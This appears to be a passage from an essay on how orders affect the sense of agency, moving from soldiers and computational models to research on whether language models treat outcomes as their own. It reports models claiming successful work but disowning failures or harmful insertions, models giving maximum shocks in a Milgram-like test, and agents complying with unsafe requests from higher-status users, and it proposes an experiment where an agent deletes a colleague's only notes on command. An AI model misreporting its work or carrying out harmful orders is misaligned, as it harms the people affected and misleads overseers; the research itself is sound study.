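A soldier who obeys responsibly keeps enough control over his decisions to examine an order and resist it if it is seriously wrong. Armies need this, but they also need discipline, which consists partly in carrying out orders promptly without thinking much about them. Vallini adds that international law cannot make disobedience the general rule in an organisation that has to act quickly and together, because the organisation would ignore such a rule.

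Brigaglia proposes training soldiers to sort orders quickly and almost automatically. They would carry out normal orders at once, but pause to think through any order that seemed suspicious before acting on it. He wants the threshold for pausing to be lower than manifest criminality, which may be a fair standard for punishing a soldier but would let too many bad orders through.

An invented example shows why it is difficult to train soldiers to pause only over unlawful orders. Suppose a unit receives 1,000 orders, 10 of them unlawful, and its soldiers pause over 90% of the unlawful orders and 5% of the lawful ones. They would catch 9 unlawful orders but also pause over about 50 lawful ones, so only about 15% of their pauses would be justified. Under fire, those delays could lead to deaths. Training would have to reduce the false alarms without making soldiers miss more unlawful orders.

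Brigaglia is encouraged by the finding that officers trained to take responsibility differed from privates in the military study, although that study did not follow anyone through training. Exercises that mixed lawful and unlawful orders would be more informative. Instructors could record how quickly soldiers carried out the lawful orders and how often they questioned the unlawful ones, before and after training. The training would be worthwhile if soldiers questioned unlawful orders more often without carrying out lawful ones much more slowly, even if their sense of agency stayed the same.

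Vallini also wants armies to change the conditions in which soldiers receive orders, since a soldier who has learned to question an order needs time to do so and someone to ask. Much of this is up to commanders, and he is inclined to think that those who neglect such training should be liable for the crimes that follow, under the Rome Statute's rule on failing to prevent them.

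## Computational models of the sense of agency

Explaining why an order should change someone's sense of agency requires an account of how that sense arises. A computational model describes this process as a series of calculations, so researchers can work out whether an order would change the result.

### The comparator model

The comparator model began as a theory of how the brain controls movement. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, describe the standard version. Applied to someone who presses a key to produce a tone, it has five steps:

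1. She has a goal, hearing the tone, and an "inverse model" in her brain works out which command to the muscles should achieve it.
2. Her brain sends the command and keeps a copy of it.
3. A "forward model" uses the copy to predict what she will see, hear and feel.
4. A comparator measures the difference between this prediction and what she then senses.
5. If the difference is small, she feels that she produced the tone. The larger it is, the weaker her sense of agency.

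The prediction helps control movement itself. Moore explains that a motor system that relied only on feedback would be slow to correct errors. The prediction also separates voluntary from passive movement. Carruthers (2010) notes in *The case for the comparator model* that when an outside force moves someone's finger, her brain has either no prediction or a different one, so what she senses does not match a prediction.

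The comparator model does not by itself predict that orders affect the sense of agency. An agent who is told to press F sends a command to her finger, just as she does when she chooses F herself, and the tone is equally predictable. The comparator should therefore treat ordered actions like chosen ones, but the average interval estimates for ordered actions in 2016 were closer to those for passive movements. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of agency for movements*, raise the broader problem that the model came from studies of the sensations that accompany a movement. It may therefore not explain the sense of agency over an outside event such as a tone.

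Schreiner and colleagues tested whether the sense of agency depends on prediction at all. In each of two experiments, 16 people moved a pen towards a target on a screen without seeing their arm or the cursor. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, sometimes falsely. If agency depends on prediction, people who narrowly missed should have felt more responsible for a red target than for a green one. Instead, participants felt more responsible for green targets whether they had hit or missed, so their ratings depended on whether the feedback matched their goal. However, because they couldn't see their arm or the cursor, some may not have been able to tell a near miss from a hit.

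Comparing the outcome with a goal instead of a prediction does not explain why orders reduce the sense of agency. Participants who aimed where the experimenters told them to still felt responsible when they seemed to succeed. Someone who presses the F key on orders also gets the result she was aiming for, so this comparison would not predict a reduced sense of agency.

### Choosing an action

The comparator works after the action, but another theory locates part of the sense of agency earlier, in how smoothly a person selects an action. According to the review *Synthetic agency* (Legaspi, He and Toyoizumi, 2019), this theory implies that freely chosen actions should produce a stronger sense of agency than instructed or coerced ones.

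The prediction depends on how one measures smoothness, or "fluency". Legaspi and colleagues suggest that an artificial system could use the entropy of its action probabilities, with higher entropy meaning lower fluency:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In an invented example, an agent who is equally likely to press F or H has an entropy of 1 bit. If an order makes her 95% likely to press F, her entropy falls to 0.29 bits. She now selects the key more fluently, so by this measure an order should strengthen her sense of agency. The other suggested measure, the number of actions available, gives the expected reduction, because an order leaves her fewer options.

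### Weighing several cues

Cue integration gives an order a more obvious place. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, propose that the brain works out who caused an event in the way it estimates an object's size from sight and touch. It combines the available cues and gives more weight to the reliable ones. In the simplest version, each cue *i* supplies an estimate xᵢ with a spread of σᵢ, and the combined estimate is:

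Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σⱼ²)

As an example with invented numbers, let 0 mean "someone else did this" and 1 mean "I did this". A motor cue gives 0.9 with a spread of 0.1, and an order acts as a contextual cue of 0.3 with a spread of 0.2. Weighted by reliability, the motor cue counts for 0.8 and the contextual cue for 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.78. If the motor cue were as unreliable as the contextual cue, the estimate would be 0.6. Moore and Fletcher also allow for prior expectations, which count for more when they are strong.

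Moore and Fletcher describe an experiment in which binding was stronger when participants believed that they had produced the outcome than when they believed a confederate had. But people acting under orders are not told that someone else produced the outcome. Moore and Fletcher also report that a hint about the outcome influenced the sense of agency less when people moved voluntarily than when they did not. Pressing a key on orders is voluntary, so their account suggests that the order should have only a modest influence.

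Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, suggest that emotion can alter both the cues to agency and their weights, though they describe the evidence for their framework as limited. If emotion does this, an unpleasant order could weaken the sense of agency even if the movement and the tone stayed the same. But researchers could also explain almost any result by choosing the weights after seeing it.

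### A Bayesian model of the perceived delay

*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (Legaspi and Toyoizumi, 2019) turns the idea into a model that predicts times in milliseconds. The model describes an observer who receives imprecise signals about when she pressed a key and when a tone sounded. She estimates both times and decides whether the keypress caused the tone. The table uses simplified symbols and gives values for the voluntary keypresses in the 2002 clock experiment.

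| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a, o | Times at which the signals of the keypress and the tone arrive | Vary by trial |
| σₐ, σₒ | Spread of these arrival times | 66 and 72 ms |
| μ | Delay she expects if the keypress caused the tone | 230 ms |
| s | Spread of that expected delay | 10 ms |
| p | Causal prior, her belief before the trial that the keypress causes the tone | 0.9 |

Let g be the sensed delay minus the expected one, g = (o − a) − μ, and let v = σₐ² + σₒ² + s². The observer compares the best causal explanation with the best explanation in which the two events are unrelated:

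r = [p / (1 − p)] × [T / (s√(2π))] × exp(−g² / 2v)

Here T is 250 milliseconds, the range of times that the model considers for each event. If r is above 1, she accepts that the keypress caused the tone and adjusts both times:

perceived keypress = a + (σₐ² / v) × g

perceived tone = o − (σₒ² / v) × g

If r is below 1, she leaves both times as she sensed them.

#### One trial worked through

Suppose the keypress signal arrives at 10 milliseconds and the tone signal at 340 (both times are invented). The sensed delay is 330 milliseconds, so g = 330 − 230 = 100, and v = 66² + 72² + 10² = 9,640. With a causal prior of 0.9, r is about 53, so the observer accepts the causal explanation. The perceived keypress moves to 10 + 0.452 × 100 = 55 milliseconds and the perceived tone to 340 − 0.538 × 100 = 286, which shortens the perceived delay to 231 milliseconds.

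Legaspi and Toyoizumi propose that the sense of agency corresponds to the observer's confidence in this causal estimate:

confidence = [√v / (2πσₐσₒs)] × C, where C / (1 − C) = r × s / √v

Confidence, C, is the probability that the keypress caused the tone, given the signals. It is therefore high when the observer already believes in the causal link, the delay is close to what she expects, and the signals are precise.

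The next table shows the effect of changing only the causal prior. The last column averages over many trials, with signals that vary as they did in 2002. All the results are illustrative.

| Causal prior | r on this trial | Perceived delay on this trial (ms) | Confidence, relative to the first row | Average perceived delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53 | 231 | 100% | 231 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 231 | 45% | 236 |
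| 0.1 | 0.66 | 330 | 7% | 258 |

On each trial, the observer either accepts the causal explanation and adjusts the perceived delay in full, or makes no adjustment. A lower prior lengthens the average perceived delay because the observer accepts the explanation on fewer trials. Confidence changes more gradually, so reducing the prior from 0.9 to 0.5 more than halves confidence here but lengthens the average delay by only 5 milliseconds. A similar difference could explain why responsibility ratings fell in the 2021 scanner experiment although interval estimates did not change. But Legaspi and Toyoizumi link confidence to the immediate feeling of agency and shifts in perceived time to the judgement of agency, which reverses the usual reading of interval estimates as a reflection of the feeling.

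#### How well the model fits

The model reproduces the direction of the 2002 results better than their size. On average, its formulas shorten the perceived interval by about 28 milliseconds for voluntary keypresses and lengthen it by about 46 for involuntary twitches, while the experiment found 61 and 58. Changing the expected delay cannot fix both figures, because a shorter expected delay increases the shortening but reduces the lengthening.

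Intention has no separate role in the model. Legaspi and Toyoizumi gave twitches the same causal prior as voluntary keypresses, 0.9. The results for the two differ because people sensed a twitch about 83 milliseconds late and a keypress only 6 milliseconds late, which left the sensed delay after a twitch shorter than the expected 230 milliseconds. Legaspi and Toyoizumi conclude that binding depends on perceived causation, which the experiments with machines and virtual hands had already made plausible. They predict that even an unintended movement could produce a strong sense of agency if people sensed it precisely enough.

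They also fitted the model to an experiment by Wolpe and others, in which background noise made the tone harder to hear. To match the results, they lowered the causal prior from 0.9 to 0.6 and then 0.5 as the noise increased. People plausibly doubt a causal link more when they can barely hear the tone, but nobody measured those beliefs independently.

### What an order might change

Lowering the causal prior is hard to justify as a way to represent coercion, even though it is the most obvious one. The prior concerns whether the keypress causes the tone, and an agent under orders has no reason to doubt that it does. She might see the experimenter as the real cause of the shock, but the model has no variable for a person who decides on an action that someone else performs.

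With the values above, even lowering the prior from 0.9 to 0.1 lengthens the average perceived delay by only 27 milliseconds, compared with 67 milliseconds in the first 2016 experiment. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 2016 delays varied around an average of 500 milliseconds. If agents expected a delay of about that length, the model would lengthen short delays and shorten long ones by similar amounts, so changing the prior would hardly affect the average.

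Orders might instead make the agent's sense of when she pressed the key less precise, perhaps because she is attending to the experimenter. Doubling this imprecision, σₐ, to 132 milliseconds lowers confidence on the example trial by about a quarter but changes the average perceived delay by less than one millisecond. This would weaken agency, as Legaspi and Toyoizumi define it, without lengthening the interval estimates.

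Orders could also increase μ, the delay the agent expects. When she accepts the causal explanation, her perceived delay rises almost as much as μ does, so raising μ by 67 milliseconds would reproduce the 2016 difference. But this match would not be evidence about agency unless there were a reason for an order to make her expect a later tone.

Single-trial estimates could help distinguish these possibilities because they show variation that group averages cannot. A moderate reduction in the causal prior should leave some estimates near the expected delay and others near the sensed one, whereas a longer expected delay should move nearly all the adjusted estimates.

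As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a model of the sense of agency fitted to data from a coercion experiment. Legaspi and Toyoizumi fitted their model only to the two clock experiments. *Crowdsourcing punishment* (2019) is closer in subject because it uses a decision model to study how a group's preferences influence whether people punish wrongdoers. The model separates a person's initial leaning from how much evidence they need before deciding. A similar model might describe how agents decide whether to obey, but it would not explain how much they feel that the outcome is their own.

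A model of coercion would also have to explain why the ratings and interval estimates of the commanders in *Only giving orders?* diverged.

### Robots that identify their own effects

Some researchers have built parts of these models into machines. Robots make noise when they move, which interferes with their hearing. *A match does not make a sense* (Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius, 2019) describes a system that predicts the sounds of its own movements and filters them out, so that sounds from elsewhere are easier to detect.

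*Building a robotic self* (Butz, Hafner and Lanillos, 2026) describes a robot that learns how its commands change what its camera records. In front of a mirror, its predictions are accurate and it classifies the moving image as itself. When it faces a person or another robot, its prediction errors are larger and it does not classify what it sees as itself. A second robot, which has learned what its own face looks like, reaches for a coloured sticker on its face because the sticker causes a large prediction error.

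Other systems use an estimate of control to guide behaviour. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated AI agent whose "sense of control" depends on how predictable its situation is and feeds back into how it controls its actions. *Investigation of the Sense of Agency in Social Cognition* (Ohata and Tani, 2020) simulates a robot and a human imitating each other. In this simulation, changing how tightly the robot's neural network regulated complexity affected both the strength of its modelled agency and the interaction.

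Legaspi and colleagues suggest a further use, in which a machine estimates how much control its user feels and gives less help when that feeling drops. They also argue that a comparator is not enough, because a system needs to reason about what would have happened otherwise. In their example, a boy fires a toy gun at a target and misses, but the target falls. He should infer that he caused the fall if he was alone, but be less sure if other children were shooting too.

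Zaadnoordijk and colleagues similarly object that detecting a match between prediction and outcome lets a robot sort events into two classes, but does not give it a representation of itself as their cause. These systems also do not show that a machine feels anything. Butz and colleagues set subjective experience aside and assess what their robots do. They note that researchers could look for a robotic counterpart to temporal binding only indirectly, for example in processing time. Forch and Hamker (2021), in *Building and Understanding the Minimal Self*, also warn against drawing conclusions about the human self from robots.

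A robot with a comparator would not distinguish a movement it selected from one a person ordered, because it would issue the motor command and predict the result in both cases. To represent the difference, it would also have to record where each goal came from. It could then report that it had moved an object and that its operator had decided on the move. This record would help people trace responsibility for an accident, whether or not the robot had a sense of agency.

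## Whether language models treat outcomes as their own

A robot could distinguish a movement it was ordered to make from one it chose only if it had a record of where its goals came from. Language models usually have such a record, because the text they work from includes the instructions they have received. An AI agent built on a language model can also use tools, so it might delete a file because a user told it to or because it chose that step itself.

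Self-attribution means that a system treats an action or outcome as its own product, either in its reports or in its internal processing. A system would show a functional analogue of the effect of orders on people if it self-attributed the same action and outcome differently depending on whether it chose the action or was ordered to take it. For example, an AI agent might delete the same file in two conversations, once by choice and once on orders, and later claim less responsibility for the loss in the second. The analogue is "functional" because it is defined by what the system does and how its parts affect one another, without assuming that the system does or doesn't feel anything.

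No published experiment seems to have tested for this difference directly. Researchers have tested the simpler question of whether a model can distinguish its own words from words someone else put into its reply.

### The intended-word test

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It selects each one by passing the text so far through many layers of calculation, whose intermediate results are called activations. It then adds it to the text and repeats the process. A user with the right kind of access can therefore write the start of a reply, called a "prefill", and the model will continue from there.

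In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic employee, used prefills to study nine of the company's Claude models. The model reads a sentence and must name the word that comes to mind. The experimenter replaces its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically reply that it was an accident. The paper first appeared online in October 2025, and Anthropic announced it in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025).

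Lindsey then changed the model's earlier activations. Lindsey found the pattern for "bread" by recording the activations produced by a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. Adding this pattern while the model read the sentence, before the prefill, made the model more likely to reply that it had meant to say "bread". The model also made up a reason the word had come to mind.

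Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, Lindsey added the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the replies did not change merely because the activations were disturbed. Adding the "bread" pattern after the prefill did not have the same effect, so the model's reply seems to depend on its state before the word appeared. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, since the added pattern might have changed what it read.

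Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, showed the largest drop in the share of replies that called the word an accident, and many of the others showed a smaller drop. Lindsey charts these rates but gives no exact figures in the main text. The 20% success rate reported for Opus 4.1 comes from a separate test, in which the model had to notice and name a concept added to its activations. The nine Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials of that test.

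The intended-word test resembles the comparator model of human agency because both compare an output with something computed earlier. Lindsey suggests that a fairly simple mechanism could measure how well the word fits the earlier activations. Such a mechanism would be enough for a limited kind of self-attribution, but the test involves no orders or harm.

### Replications and criticism in 2026

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a related test on the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B. They used pairs of prompts, such as a request to think of any food and a request to describe haggis. The model answered one prompt and then reported whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Before the model reported this, the researchers replaced its stored activations for that prompt with those for the other prompt in the pair.

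When the model had freely chosen a food and the researchers replaced its stored prompt with the one about haggis, it wrongly reported a prefill. The swap had this effect at some point in the reply for all eight topics. The researchers also tried the reverse on five topics, by prefilling an answer about haggis to the open request and then storing the haggis prompt. Before the swap, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, the probability was 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four.

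Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. However, they changed the model's record of the question, and an answer about pizza does not fit a request to describe haggis, whoever wrote the answer. The model could therefore have reached the same verdicts by checking whether the answer fit the question. The original test is less open to this objection because the model could still read its sentence correctly.

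They also found a sign of self-recognition that does not require asking the model anything. Models were less uncertain about the next word when reading their own text than when reading another model's. This difference was almost absent in the smallest models and in versions trained only to predict text. It also seems to involve a different mechanism from the model's explicit verdict. Researchers cannot assume that one measure will track the other, as is also true of people's interval estimates and responsibility ratings.

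Other replications use a separate test, which measures whether models notice an added concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the effect in large open models, but found that the models could detect something unusual without reliably identifying the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also reports detection in open models. Macar, one of its two lead authors, describes the detection rates as modest and says the ability is absent before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

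In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what such detection means. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations directly. Four open models often classified these trials as tampering with their activations, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The models may therefore have been detecting something unusual rather than a change to their internal state. Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on the same model because nobody outside Anthropic has access to its activations.

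They did not examine the intended-word test, but a similar doubt applies to it. When a model replies that a word was an accident, this may show only that the word was unexpected. If so, orders could have the opposite effect from the one seen in people. An order to say "bread" makes that word more predictable, so the model would be more likely to report that it intended the word.

### Credit, blame and format

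Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models whether earlier replies in a conversation were their own ("me" or "not me"). In one experiment, they inserted text that went against the model's usual preferences, such as its choice between two kinds of game. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and none of its own unaltered text. With more helpful questions, it detected up to 95% of one type of insertion.

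In longer tasks, the models' answers about authorship depended on more than who had produced the work. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful attempts at programming problems as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Hidden formatting marks also influenced the answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that such answers reflect both whether a model recognizes its own work and how it assigns credit or responsibility.

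Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the seriously harmful actions that had been inserted into its conversations. The researchers had no examples of similar actions that it had taken, so they could not tell whether it recognised that the inserted actions were not its own or would disown any harmful action. Any test of the effect of orders would need to separate these possibilities.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge an action more leniently when it is presented as their own.

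### What obedience experiments have measured

Several recent experiments test how language models respond to authority, but their reported results mainly concern obedience. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested 11 models in eight conditions. Most reached or came close to the highest shock before refusing, and some of their replies expressed distress. A bystander could also express distress, so these replies don't show that the models treated the shocks as their own doing.

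*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that AI agents were more likely to comply with an unsafe request when they had lower status than the person or agent making it. *CoBRA* (2025) measures authority bias with written scenarios based on Milgram's experiment. Both results concern compliance, and neither shows whether a model attributes a harmful outcome to itself less when it acts on orders.

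### A test with three conditions

Researchers could study how orders affect self-attribution by putting an AI agent in a simulated office where it has to free up storage. The agent knows in advance that it must delete one of two folders and that each contains the only copy of a colleague's notes. In the free-choice condition, a user asks it to choose which folder to delete. In the neutral condition, the user asks it to delete a particular folder. In the command condition, the user claims to be its supervisor, orders it to delete that same folder and says it is not allowed to refuse.

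The researchers would run the free-choice trial first and then name the same folder in the other two conditions. All three trials would end with the same deletion and the same message from the colleague who lost the notes. The AI agent would have to write the deletion command itself, since models can treat prefilled actions differently from their own. If it refused in one condition, the researchers would record the refusal and exclude all three matching trials from the comparison.

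#### Reports

After the colleague's message, the researchers would ask the model to rate its own responsibility and the user's, each from 0 to 100. Unlike in experiments on people, they could ask each question in a fresh copy of the conversation, so that one answer could not influence the other.

They would also need to show the model the same events, but attributed to a different AI agent. Suppose the model gave these average ratings of how responsible whichever agent deleted the folder was.

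| Agent that deleted the folder | Free choice | Neutral instruction | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 80 | 65 | 40 |
| Another AI agent | 80 | 68 | 46 |

The model's rating of itself falls by 40 points between free choice and command, 15 with the loss of choice and 25 with the pressure. But its rating of the other agent falls by 34 points, so only 6 of the 40 points are specific to its own action. The other 34 could reflect a general rule that orders reduce responsibility.

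#### Internal states

Researchers could train a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a passage is the model's own output or a prefill. They would then apply the classifier to the activations recorded while the model reads the colleague's message, which is identical in all three conditions. If the activations after a command looked less like those for the model's own output, this would be evidence of a difference in processing.

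The classifier might instead be detecting traces of the order. To check this, the researchers could include conversations in which the user gives the same order to another AI agent and leaves the model free to choose. After the deletion, they could also replace the stored activations for the command with those for the free-choice request. If the model's reported responsibility then rose, the report would depend on those activations. But this would not show whether the activations represent the model's own part in the deletion or only what the user asked.

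#### Repair

Later, a different user could give the AI agent an unrelated task with a limit of 20 steps. While working, the agent would come across a tool that could recover the deleted notes but would use some of those steps. The researchers would count the steps it spent on recovery without being asked. The supervisor would first have to withdraw the original order in every condition that included one, so that the agent would have no reason to think restoring the notes would defy it.

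If a model did less to repair the damage after deleting notes on command than after choosing to delete them, that would be evidence that orders affect more than the excuses it gives. The experiment would again need trials in which another AI agent deleted the notes. If the model also did less to repair the damage when that agent had been ordered to delete them than when the agent had chosen to, its behaviour would reflect a general rule about repairing damage.

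### Alternative explanations

#### Imitation of human excuses

Models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people blaming those who gave them orders. A model could reproduce this pattern without tracking its own part in an outcome. Anvesh Rao Vijjini, a computer scientist quoted in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, says that models are "simply copying" the dynamics of real conversations. Some experiments directly encourage imitation. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2023 version of Milgram's experiment in which researchers asked models to play human participants.

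Comparing the model's ratings of itself with its ratings of another AI agent would help, but people excuse themselves more readily than they excuse others, and a model could imitate that too. Researchers could give the same conversations to an earlier version of the model trained only to predict text. If its continuations showed the same pattern, imitation would be enough to explain it. The repair measure has a similar weakness, because human writing contains many stories about people making amends.

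#### Wording

A command is usually longer and sterner than a request, and either difference could change the ratings. To match the tone, the free-choice prompt could include equally stern language about, say, the deadline. Researchers should also use many versions of each prompt. Wang and colleagues found that changing the question altered how often models disowned prefilled text, and that warning models about prefills made them disown more of their own text as well.

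#### Training to comply

Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model might treat a polite request as being as binding as an order. The neutral and command conditions would then give the same result, although pressure might affect a model trained differently. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examined moral dilemmas that included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are at risk. Varying the circumstances of these dilemmas changed people's judgements a great deal but hardly affected those of models. The paper suggests that models stick to the command because they are trained to follow instructions.

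The free-choice condition is not entirely free, since the user still asks the model to delete a folder. Developers may also have trained the model to apologise readily, and it might then claim full responsibility in every condition. If so, similar ratings across conditions would be weak evidence of how it processes the outcome. Comparing versions of the model with more and less of this training would show how much the training affects the ratings.

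### Keshet's argument and the functionalist reply

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models do not own their outputs as commitments, whatever they say about those outputs when asked. On this account, only an agent that can endorse its actions, revise them and answer for them can be morally responsible. Such an agent must be able to take its actions as its own, and its thoughts must have meaning for the agent itself. A thermometer that displays 22°C does not meet the second requirement, because the number has meaning only for the people who read it.

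Keshet thinks language models lack both features. At each step, a model calculates how probable each possible next word is, and a sampling procedure picks one. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, but Keshet argues that this random variation does not make the model the author of its answer. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking one, without treating either statement as binding on itself. If Keshet is right, even the free-choice condition involves no choice in the sense that matters for moral responsibility.

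Functionalists define mental states by what causes them, what they cause and how they interact with one another. They could say that someone owns an action if they have a state that links it to their earlier plans and leads them to answer for it and repair the damage. On this view, a model with such a state would own its actions even though it is made of different material from a brain. The philosopher Christian List defines agency in a similarly functional way. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) explains that List requires states that represent how things are, states that represent how the system would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both.

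Keshet replies that a system can produce the same outputs as an agent without its states meaning anything to it. This is a good objection to anyone who relies only on a model's answers, since a huge list of prepared replies could give the same answers. It is weaker against functionalists who also consider how the system works inside. Lindsey's test provides some evidence about those inner workings, because changing the model's earlier activations changed whether it disowned a word.

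If "ownership" is understood functionally, that result is hard to reconcile with Keshet's claim that the computation behind an output involves no self-reference or ownership. But Keshet also requires the action to have meaning for the system itself, and the three-condition test could not show whether it does, so functionalists and Keshet could agree on all its results and still disagree about whether the model owned the deletion.

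Keshet writes that models do not use sampling during training. This is true only when they learn to predict existing text. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples answers and training makes the more successful ones more likely, so the model's own outputs help shape its later behaviour. This weakens the contrast with human learning, but it does not show that the model is committed to what it writes.

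### Why self-attribution would not reveal what a system wants

Suppose the three-condition test showed that a model attributed the deletion to itself less after a command, as measured by its ratings, activations and attempts at repair. The model might still favour deleting that folder, since it selected the same one in the free-choice trial. The command could change the model's record of who made the decision without changing which folder it would select. People, too, can feel less ownership of an action they wanted to take.

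Whether a model claims an outcome as its own does not always show whether it was trying to achieve it. In the intended-word test, Lindsey changed a model's activations to make it more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread", although nothing in the test gave it a reason to favour that word. Similarly, models that disown failed programming attempts may still have been trying to solve the problem.

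Researchers would learn more about an AI agent's preferences by letting it give something up to cancel the order, such as some of the steps left for its main task. If it repeatedly made this trade to save one colleague's notes but not the other's, across different wordings and supervisors, that would be evidence that it prefers one outcome to the other, even without its ratings of its own responsibility.
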